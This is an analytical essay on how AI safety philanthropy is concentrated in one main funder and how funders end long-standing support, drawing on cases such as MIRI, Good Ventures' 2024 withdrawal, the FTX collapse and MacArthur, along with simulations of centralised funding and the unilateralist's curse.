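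This seriously challenges the idea that enthusiasm from only one reviewer reveals hidden quality. But no reviewer in the study had a golden ticket, and reviewers may know things about a proposal that their scores do not show. The papers also described finished work, while the work in a grant proposal may fail. Wang could find later citations for only about 70 percent of the papers, and looked at average citations, but supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs.

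Some indirect evidence supports letting individuals fund proposals that divide reviewers. According to Wang, ARPA-E's managers tended to choose such proposals, and the projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term. However, those managers also supervised the work afterwards, which a reviewer with a golden ticket does not do.

Villum has used decisive votes since 2017, but the published study of them relies on interviews and surveys about how much risk grantees thought they were taking. The US National Science Foundation proposed its own trials in its 2027 budget request. It could test whether decisive votes identify good work by honouring a random half of them, spending the rest of the money on the proposals with the next-best average scores, and following all the applicants for ten years.

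## Dependence on one main funder in AI safety

In a field with several funders, a researcher whose unusual proposal fails at one can take it to another. In AI safety, few funders can match Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### How concentrated the money is

The 1 November 2026 version of Manifund's bulletin gives figures for 13 funders. The largest after Coefficient are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors; Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit; the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

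| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | 0.33 |

AI safety philanthropy was about as concentrated in 2025 as a field with just under two equal funders, and in 2026 as a field with three. This comparison uses the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration that is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. A field with one funder scores 1, and a field with ten equal funders scores 0.1.

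Coefficient's giving has more than doubled, but its share is falling because the other funders' combined giving should grow more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million. Coefficient is still much larger than the other funders. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026), more than twice what all the other listed funders gave in 2025.

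These figures are rough. Coefficient's 2025 total includes $85 million from a fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that money lowers Coefficient's share to 67 percent. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some large AI grants. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants.

The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is the least certain. Manifund estimated it from the foundation's statements, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. The foundation also counts biosecurity as part of the same programme, so some of the $250 million will go to work that isn't AI safety research. If the foundation is excluded, Coefficient's share in 2026 is 62 percent and the index is 0.42, so concentration still falls, but by much less.

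Counting by organisation also hides how much of the money comes from the same donors. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors consider the same applications. Coefficient Giving itself has one main donor, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

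The bulletin leaves out most government spending and everything that AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for either. These figures therefore understate the options of a researcher whom a company would hire, though that researcher might not be able to continue the same agenda there.

### Where else a team could apply

The index counts every dollar outside Coefficient as an alternative, but applicants can't easily apply for most of that money. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't accept applications for AI safety work. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly choose grantees through their own research.

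Only six of the 13 funders take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. Most of this comes from SFF and Lightcone Commons. The other four are much smaller, and at least three mainly make small grants. BlueDot's grants, for example, go up to $200,000.

One of these grants could support a single researcher but not a large laboratory. In 2026 Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. Replacing $35 million a year would take more than half of what SFF expects to give in 2026. Coefficient also urges its strongest grantees to spend more on compute and salaries, and says it is especially proud of cases in which its staff encouraged them to propose bigger plans. A group that expands in this way can attempt more ambitious research, but it becomes harder for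 other funders to support.

### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 could eventually create several funders of Coefficient's size. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of money. Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff have joined a donation programme in which the company matches each share they pledge with one or three more. At the offer price of $83 a share, the fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares would be worth roughly $136 billion. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth another $112 billion at that price, but these promises are not legally binding.

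One percent of $136 billion is $1.36 billion, more than Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. If a single new fund gave that much in a year, the index would fall only from 0.33 to 0.29, because the new fund would supply 42 percent of the total. If five new funds each gave a fifth of that amount, the index would fall to 0.15.

None of this money has changed the position of AI safety groups yet. Anthropic has not announced when the Public Benefit Fund will start making grants or how much will go to AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and donors who put shares into donor-advised funds, a kind of charitable account, have no deadline for passing them on.

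Groups that evaluate or criticise AI companies may also be reluctant to depend on people whose wealth comes from such a company. Astralis, for instance, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The same concern applies less strongly to Coefficient, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

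### How dependence can change an agenda

In the 1970s the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed resource dependence theory to explain why organisations comply with outsiders' wishes. They argued that an outsider has the most influence when it controls something the organisation can't do without, can decide freely who receives it, and has few competitors. Coefficient meets all three conditions for many AI safety groups. A group that knows it depends on one funder will consider that funder's likely reaction when it makes plans, so Coefficient can influence it without making threats.

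Suppose a group's current work is worth 100 units a year, and its leaders have found a new direction that would be worth 130. They think there is a 25 percent chance that their main funder would dislike the change and withdraw. If nobody could replace the money, the group would close, so the expected value of changing direction is 97.5 (0.75 × 130), and the group should continue its current work. If other funders would replace half the budget, and this would support half as much work, the expected value rises to about 114 (0.75 × 130 + 0.25 × 65), and the group should change direction.

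Dependence on one funder can also push a group out of a good agenda. Suppose a group's current work is worth 100, but its funder now favors a topic on which the group's work would be worth 80, and there is a 25 percent chance that the funder will drop the group if it doesn't switch. With no other funders, staying has an expected value of 75, so the group should switch to the worse topic. If other funders would replace half the lost money, staying is worth 87.5 and the group should stay. One dominant funder can therefore cause too much persistence while its preferences are stable and too little when they change.

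Grant terms can make this worse. A proposal describes what a team expects to do, but when the team has only one funder, the description starts to work like a promise. If the grant pays only for interpretability, the team hires interpretability researchers, and changing direction later requires both new staff and the funder's permission. A group with several funders can sometimes start new work with one grant while it finishes the old with another.

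Grantees may also try to guess what the funder wants. The best evidence for this is Open Philanthropy's *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly*, an undated post from before the organisation changed its name. In it, the organisation says that a casual suggestion from its staff occasionally leads a grantee to return with a major proposal to carry it out, sometimes despite thinking, for good reasons, that the suggestion is a bad one. Prospective grantees can also mistake casual interest for encouragement and put a lot of planning into something the funder never seriously considered.

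According to the post, Open Philanthropy does not get much criticism by default and may not be hearing about avoidable mistakes. The post's remedies include labelling remarks as off-the-cuff, asking grantees directly for complaints and seeking out people too powerful to care what Open Philanthropy thinks. These may help, but grantees can still learn what the funder thinks from a remark labelled off-the-cuff.

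### What it costs to redirect a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH calls for proposals on chosen topics to measure the cost of redirecting scientists, and found that even slight changes in direction were expensive. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work. A draft of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a small change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract gives no figure.

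Coefficient may be able to redirect researchers more cheaply than NIH can. Scientists who ignored one of NIH's calls could still ask NIH to fund a project of their own choosing. An AI safety group without that alternative may accept a change that an NIH scientist would refuse. The group still loses expertise and time when it changes direction, but the funder doesn't have to pay a premium to persuade it.

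Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost of directed funding. Because scientists respond most to funding calls close to their own work, a large funder may change a field mostly by deciding which groups grow, without persuading any of them to change topic.

### The case for several large funders

Philanthropic advisers are among those who want donors to build rivals to Coefficient. They have an interest in the outcome, since all of them advise donors for a living and some run their own funds, but their arguments don't depend on that interest. They think the number of funders matters less than whether another funder could become a group's main supporter if the first one withdrew. By that test, much of AI safety depends on Coefficient, however many funders the bulletin lists.

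When a field has one main funder, a single programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether a group survives. Officers have blind spots, and colleagues in the same office are likely to share some of them. Smaller funders may follow the main funder's assessments, in which case a group it rejects can't turn to them either. The whole field also depends on the wealth and reputation of one organisation. In 2022 the FTX Foundation, which had promised large sums to AI safety, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it, and it was much less important to the field than Coefficient is now.

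Coefficient's own forecasts show how much the field depends on its plans. In March 2026 its chief executive warned in a letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by a member of Coefficient's staff, forecast about $1 billion for the year. The increase over 2025 would be nearly four times what all the other listed funders together gave in 2025. Those funders could not have made up for a cut of similar size.

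The same post describes a staff shortage so severe that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. In the comments, Coefficient's representative explained why groups it admires can still be short of money. Some fall below its threshold for additional funding. Others are waiting for an officer to have time, or received a grant too recently for Coefficient to review them again. Some are looking for other funders and finding that money from elsewhere is scarcer. When a group is short of money because the main funder is busy, its lack of funding is not evidence about the quality of its agenda, though outsiders may assume that it is.

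### Replies from the other side

Coefficient's strongest advantage is experience. It has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has private information about how they turned out. A new foundation would start without this experience, and might have to hire its staff from Coefficient or from the small circle of people who already share Coefficient's views. If the two funders thought alike, the new one would only slightly improve the chances of an applicant Coefficient had rejected.

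A funder's size also lets it make large bets. In 2026, Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Apart from Coefficient, only Longview and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give that much to all their AI grantees combined. Coefficient can also move quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. If ten smaller funders had needed to agree before either organisation could start, the delay might have discouraged both founders.

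The argument from lower overheads is weaker. The chief executive writes that Coefficient moves an unusually large amount of money per staff member. By the bulletin's estimates, it will give about $13 million per full-time employee working on AI safety in 2026. The figure for the other funders combined is about $10 million, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, whose tiny team would distort the comparison. The gap is modest, and some of the smaller funders give more per employee than Coefficient, although several also rely on part-time evaluators not counted here. Moving more money per person is also only an advantage if the grants are equally good.

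Coefficient can also diversify its own grants. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. According to the letter, this call helped raise its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure is as much as every other listed funder gave to all kinds of AI safety work that year. A researcher whose approach appeared in the call had a much better chance of support than one would guess from the number of funders alone.

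Decisions inside Coefficient are also becoming less centralised. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. Most of its AI teams specialise by subject and plan for a range of possible arrival dates for very powerful AI. Another team plans for its arrival within a few years.

This kind of hedge protects against one officer's mistake, but not against a mistake by the leadership or the main donor. According to the recruitment post, one team turned towards creating organisations itself as staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, and it had to close a call for proposals because it lacked the people to do both. A funder with a different forecast might have kept such a call open. In the letter, the chief executive describes a related danger, the "strategic funder" who decides on the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.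 Coefficient is moving somewhat in that direction as it takes more responsibility for filling gaps in the field, and the chief executive writes that the right balance will differ between areas.

Having several independent funders also carries a risk, because any one of them could back a harmful project that the others had rejected. They could also accidentally fund the same group twice, but this seems a minor problem when so many groups have only one serious funding option.

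### What grantees have actually done

People often claim that dependence on one main funder makes AI safety groups reluctant to change direction, but they rarely measure whether it does. Advisers recall strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Any organisation with a main funder could sensibly ask this, and asking doesn't show that the plan changed. Open Philanthropy said that it periodically surveyed its grantees and let them answer anonymously, but the results do not seem to be public, and the surveys may not reach people who gave up on applying.

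Some groups have found several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. FAR.AI may still depend on Coefficient, which probably provided much of the money unless the smaller funders made unusually large grants. SFF's grants averaged about $390,000 that year, and Schmidt Sciences divided roughly $10 million among 27 projects.

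Redwood Research is the clearest case of a dependent group that changed its agenda. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it. In its first major project, in 2021, Redwood tried to train a language model to almost never continue a story in a way that injured someone. The team then moved to interpretability, and by the end of 2023 to AI control, which looks for safeguards that work even if a model is trying to get around them. Open Philanthropy's early grants were for general support rather than one named project, so Redwood could make these changes without renegotiating its funding.

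Coefficient now praises Redwood for pioneering AI control, and its latest grant is meant to let the group expand. A group that depends on one funder can evidently still change direction, at least when the grant is flexible and the funder likes the result. But Redwood is a well-known example because its third agenda succeeded, and a group that thought of a better agenda but never dared to propose it would leave no public record.

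A fairer test would compare groups that get most of their money from one funder with similar groups that have several funders, and check how much each group's work differs from its original proposal after two years. Coefficient publishes many of its grants and researchers publish their papers, but the proposals are usually private, so Coefficient or its grantees would have to supply them.

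## How philanthropic funders end long-standing support

A foundation can stop supporting a group whenever a grant expires, and it doesn't have to give a reason. If the group has one main funder, how that funder leaves can determine whether the research ends, shrinks or moves to another organisation.

### From the decision to the last payment

A funder first decides internally to end its support, which it may do because it thinks the work is weak, has new priorities or has less money. It then tells the grantee and may pay an exit grant, a final grant meant to give the organisation time to find another funder. It may also explain the decision publicly. The grantee then looks for other money, often from donors who know the old funder and wonder why it left.

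Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million a year, of which $1.2 million comes from one foundation, and has $1 million in reserve. If the foundation leaves without notice, the reserve covers the gap for 10 months. An exit grant worth one year of the foundation's support would extend this to 22 months. If finding a new main funder takes 18 months, the laboratory needs the exit grant to maintain its spending. Without it, the laboratory could make the reserve last 20 months by cutting spending to $1.4 million a year, but it might lose the people its main agenda depends on. Early notice lets it stop hiring and start applying elsewhere while it still has its full income.

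A funder's public explanation for ending support affects how other donors respond. Suppose a foundation supports 100 groups, half of which do good research. It drops 30 because it thinks their work is weak, and is wrong about 5 of them. It drops another 20 because its priorities have changed, and 10 of those do good research.

| What another donor knows about a dropped group | Chance that its research is good |
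|---|---|
| Only that the foundation left | 30% (15 of 50) |
| The foundation thought the work was weak | 17% (5 of 30) |
| The foundation's priorities changed | 50% (10 of 20) |

If a foundation stops funding 50 groups without explaining why, a donor who wants at least a 40 percent chance of good research will reject all of them. If the foundation says which groups lost their money because its priorities changed, the donor will consider those 20. The groups can't easily supply this explanation themselves, because every group has a reason to claim it.

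### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. Its main research agenda, Agent Foundations, used mathematics and logic to study how an advanced AI system could reason reliably. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published an unusually frank assessment of this work.

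Open Philanthropy reviewed five recent papers and results that MIRI had submitted. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in the review, along with eight outside academics. One programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It likened the five submissions together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

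Open Philanthropy was only tentative in its view of the potential of MIRI's agenda, partly because few people were qualified to judge it. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have enough time to discuss the work.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It thought one could argue for any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude". It expected to renew the grant once, but said it would probably stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. MIRI and its other donors therefore knew the funder's doubts and roughly when its support might end.

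Its support grew instead:

| Award | Amount | Length | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | To signal its attitude to MIRI |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | Staff renewed and enlarged the first grant |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | By combining the judgements of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | By the same committee method |

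Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017 partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had very favourably reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. After that, it gave much less public explanation for its grants. In 2020 it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that the committee had set the amount. The last grant was worth about $3.85 million a year, nearly eight times the first, but outsiders could no longer tell what the amount signalled. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists only $6.24 million of the total, because another donor working with Open Philanthropy supplied the rest.

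The overlapping grants helped MIRI plan. When the 2019 grant arrived, MIRI knew it would receive about $2.31 million from Open Philanthropy that year and at least $1.06 million in 2020, whatever the committee decided next (MIRI, 2019).

Open Philanthropy seems to have made no general-support grant to MIRI after the one in 2020, and neither organisation seems to have published a reason or mentioned an exit grant. Open Philanthropy may have decided that the stronger case it wanted had never appeared. It may also have thought that MIRI no longer needed the money, since in May 2021 MIRI announced cryptocurrency donations of about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Without a published reason, the end of the grants is weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's research.

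The loss of Open Philanthropy's money doesn't seem to have caused MIRI's change of direction either. In December 2020, with more than a year left on the last grant, MIRI's leaders wrote that the research directions they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced a new strategy that made public communication and policy its top priority. It later explained in a newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Its Agent Foundations researchers left in 2024 to look for ways to continue independently, so part of the agenda continued after the programme ended.

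MIRI could make this change without a main funder because it had savings. At the end of 2024, it had just over two years of reserves and cancelled a planned fundraiser (MIRI, 2024). In 2016, it had little more than a year of reserves. MIRI aims for two years of reserves so that it can hire people and start long projects with more confidence, according to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*.

Replacing a large funder with many small donors has been harder. In December 2025, MIRI was running its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, more than two-thirds of it in the last week of the year. SFF added $1.6 million in matching money, bringing the total to $3.4 million, less than one year of the 2020 grant. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026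 raising money, but then received the large donations it announced in June.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes". These accounted for less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched it too thin, that it had already told the affected grantees, and that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

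Good Ventures gave more explanation than MIRI's supporters ever got, but it did not list the areas it was leaving. Pollock complained in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* that the statement contained almost nothing of substance. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, shared the news in a forum post, *An update from Good Ventures*. Its readers tried to compile a list themselves, naming wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration). Berger apologised to grantees for the "negative surprise" and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

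Moskovitz explained further in the comments that each unusual area used up attention, energy and political influence, which he had less of than money. He had cut areas where his conviction was low and the risk of trouble for himself or his other work was high. He had first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but found that his early impressions did not predict which grants he would later regret. He therefore preferred to "leave potential value on the table".

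This account is hard to reconcile fully with the official statement. Moskovitz thought all the areas were valuable in expectation, but low conviction is partly a judgement about the work. He said he had long considered the case for insect welfare and remained unconvinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. Another donor could reasonably treat his doubt as weak evidence against insect welfare, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular group was doing good research.

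Lightcone Infrastructure is the best-documented example of how the end of long-standing support affects a grantee. It runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* describes two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work, which Open Philanthropy wanted to keep funding, and $370,000 was an exit grant for Lightcone's other activities.

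The 2024 withdrawal removed that distinction. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, wrote in a late 2024 fundraising post, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund the organisation. He understood the new rule to exclude any group that did even a little "rationality community building", whatever the value of its other work. Moskovitz accepted in the forum discussion that the policy used "broad strokes". Habryka also wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. He was asking for donations and had an interest in believing this, but an Open Philanthropy staff member who had worked on the grants later praised LessWrong publicly.

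Unclear boundaries can also discourage groups that still have their funding. Groups that don't know which topics or associations might lose them their funding may avoid many that the funder would have accepted. Moskovitz acknowledged a "chilling effect" and said he had not intended it. When someone asked why Good Ventures had not explained more on the forum, he replied, "Because we've communicated on the forum before". He said people wanted to debate the boundaries and he had limited time for that. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast whose hosts describe it as one-sided, Habryka said a project now had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

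Other funders took over some of the work. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost Good Ventures' support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...* reports that another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but that other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. Open Philanthropy also decided to move its grants for university student groups to another organisation, according to *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. Such a transfer can preserve a programme when the original funder no longer has time to run it.

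In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of AI policy and research on humanity's long-term future. This helps groups that survived the 16 months in between, but a team that had closed would have to hire and train people again. No AI safety funder seems to have announced a comparable withdrawal in 2025 or 2026.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

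The FTX Future Fund gave its grantees no notice. It started in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. On 10 November, as FTX was collapsing, the fund's whole team resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their resignation letter, in which they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

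The reason for the loss was widely known, so it did not reflect on the quality of any grantee's research. But groups had hired people and signed leases relying on promised grants that could no longer be paid. Some also had to return money they had already received, because FTX's bankruptcy estate was trying to recover it for creditors. The charity Effective Ventures agreed to repay about $26.8 million (Baird, 2024, *FTX fallout Effective Ventures repay crypto donations*). GiveWell, which recommends charities, returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds because it had already passed the FTX money on.

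Habryka reports that Lightcone returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. FTX's collapse also reduced Lightcone's income from SFF, because Jaan Tallinn and a fund associated with SFF helped pay for the settlement by advancing money against future donations. For some time, Lightcone would receive only half of what SFF's process awarded it.

The collapse also affected groups that had never taken FTX money. Open Philanthropy had many more applicants and less money than the year before. It paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields for about a month, and said it would have to raise its standards. It also invited FTX grantees to apply for help, and spent $753,162 on helping individuals change careers. This money was in effect an exit grant from a different funder. It gave some researchers time to find new work, but not necessarily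 to finish their existing work.

By late 2024 Lightcone had lost both FTX and Good Ventures as funders, and its annual budget had fallen from $8 million to $3 million. It survived partly because Buterin and another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, Jed McCaleb, each gave $1 million in 2023. Lightcone said it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. By June, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed $1,457,155.

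### MacArthur's departure from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation did much of what a departing funder can do when it stopped supporting work on nuclear weapons, but the field still shrank. MacArthur had funded this work since the 1980s. In 2015 it made the subject one of its "big bets", aiming to end production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. Outside evaluators later found no clear path to that goal in the time available. In July 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field by the end of 2023, and it set aside about $30 million for final grants.

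Grantees had more than two years' notice, and other funders knew the reason. But the evaluation mainly measured the programme against a very ambitious goal, eliminating the world's stocks of weapons material. A programme that fails to do that can still be worth funding because it trains arms-control experts or gives governments useful advice, so a donor would have been wrong to read the decision as a verdict on the whole field.

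The greater difficulty was that few other funders could replace MacArthur. Politico reported in 2021 that the foundation had supplied between 40 and 55 percent of the world's non-government money for nuclear policy. After it left, philanthropic funding fell from roughly $50 million to roughly $30 million a year, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had made nuclear war a more pressing concern. The Carnegie Corporation of New York kept funding the field and Longview Philanthropy started a nuclear programme, but they did not replace the lost funding.

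Final grants give each organisation time to look for money, but they don't increase the amount available from other funders. When a dominant funder leaves, all its grantees approach the same few donors at once. Suppose ten groups each need $1 million a year and the remaining funders can add only $4 million a year. Two years of exit grants would help the groups compete and plan, but six would still lose their funding unless a new donor arrived. A dominant funder can therefore do more for its field by recruiting a successor before it announces its exit. Open Philanthropy moved in this direction after the Good Ventures decision, and *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes working with other donors as a major change.

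### The case for leaving quietly

Funders have good reasons to say little. A public statement that a group's research is weak may end its chances of getting other funding, and the funder may be wrong. In the example of the 100 groups, a donor who needed only a 25 percent chance of good research would consider all 50 dropped groups after a silent exit, including the 15 good ones. If the foundation gave its reasons, the donor would reject the 30 groups it called weak, including 5 good ones. Silence therefore helps good groups when other donors will take risks, but harms them when other donors are cautious.

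Explaining why support is ending takes time, as Moskovitz found. A funder that expects a public argument whenever it ends a grant may become slower to stop weak projects and may also avoid unusual grants.

A funder could avoid some of this by giving each grantee a short letter that it may show to others. In the letter, the funder would state whether it had recently evaluated the research and whether its conclusion was a reason for leaving. The reasons would not stay fully private, because groups with favourable letters would show them and donors would become suspicious of groups that did not. But the funder would not have to criticise anyone publicly, and a group could add its own reply, as MIRI did when Open Philanthropy published its comments on the 2016 reviews. If the funder is leaving a whole area, it can publish the area's boundaries so that other grantees don't have to guess.

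A funder could also promise an exit grant from the start, much as HHMI gave investigators two years of reduced support after a failed review. Researchers would have less to fear from a risky project, and officials might find it easier to end a weak one. If a foundation supports 100 groups at $1 million a year and drops 10 of them each year, guaranteeing each dropped group a final year of full funding would take a tenth of its budget. Half funding would take about a twentieth, and might be enough for a group that could cut its costs and had savings.

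## Spreading AI safety money across several independent funders

A group that one funder rejects needs another funder that judges its work differently. Suppose five funders assess projects independently, and each rejects a good but unusual project 70 percent of the time. All five reject it 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), so at least one accepts it 83 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if there were only one funder.

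These figures hold only if each funder can afford every project it approves. If the five had to share the single funder's budget, each could approve only about a fifth as many projects. An unusual project would then have about a 6 percent chance of approval from each funder and a 27 percent chance overall, slightly less than with the single funder. Dividing a fixed budget therefore doesn't help the average unusual project.

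Splitting the money among several funders can increase the variety of research. Suppose researchers propose ten unusual agendas, and a funder's general views about AI lead it to dismiss seven of them. A single funder will back only three, even if good teams are working on the others. Five funders with unrelated views would back about eight between them, though each agenda would get little more than a third as much money. This is worthwhile if a small grant is enough to find out whether an agenda is promising, but not if that requires a large laboratory.

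### Simulations of a central funder

In *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, the philosopher Shahar Avin simulated a field in which one funder chooses all the projects. Each point on a grid is a possible project, and nearby points are similar projects. A point's height is the value of the project's results. Scientists start at random points, spend two to seven years on a project, and then try to move to the most valuable neighbouring one. To continue, they must compete with newcomers at random points for a grant, and about a fifth of the candidates succeed.

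Project values on the grid change as researchers work. Repeating a finished project is worth nothing, and a major discovery lowers the value of similar projects but raises the value of a group of projects elsewhere.

Avin compared four ways of allocating research funding. Under peer review, a panel picked the most valuable proposals, but only from those close to existing work. Under automatic renewal, existing scientists kept their funding and nobody new could enter. The other two were a lottery and, as a benchmark, an all-knowing funder that always picked the most valuable proposals.

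In Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the all-knowing funder did best on every grid. On a grid of 2,500 projects with about 350 scientists (7 projects per scientist), the other methods did about equally well, with the lottery slightly behind. On a grid of 250,000 projects with about 11,000 scientists (22 per scientist), the lottery did far better than peer review or automatic renewal. Avin explains that explorers matter more when there are more projects per scientist, and that peer review favours scientists who stay close to known work.

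Avin did not simulate several funders. Five panels with the same knowledge would presumably fail on the large grid just as one did, but additional funders could help if each knew about a different part of it. The model also exaggerates the weakness of peer review, because real panels fund some unfamiliar work. The worst projects in the model have no value, so it doesn't cover what happens when a funder backs something harmful.

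### The unilateralist's curse

If each of the five independent funders wrongly approves a harmful project 10 percent of the time, at least one approves it 41 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes the general problem. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

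Most bad research grants only waste money, but an AI safety grant could do harm if it paid for work that made dangerous models more capable or for a campaign that discredited the field. Suppose 90 of 100 unusual proposals are good and 10 are harmful. Moving from one funder to five would add about 48 good projects and 3 harmful ones. The change would be an improvement unless a harmful project does more than about 15 times as much harm as a good one does good.

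The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes that people should generally avoid acting alone in such situations. EA Forum (2022) lists ways to do this: a group can decide by a common procedure, its members can consult one another before acting, or they can adopt a norm of deferring to the others. Using the same approval rates as before, a voting rule would have these effects:

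| Rule | Good unusual project funded | Harmful project funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of five can approve | 83% | 41% |
| Two of five must approve | 47% | 8% |
| Three of five must approve | 16% | 1% |

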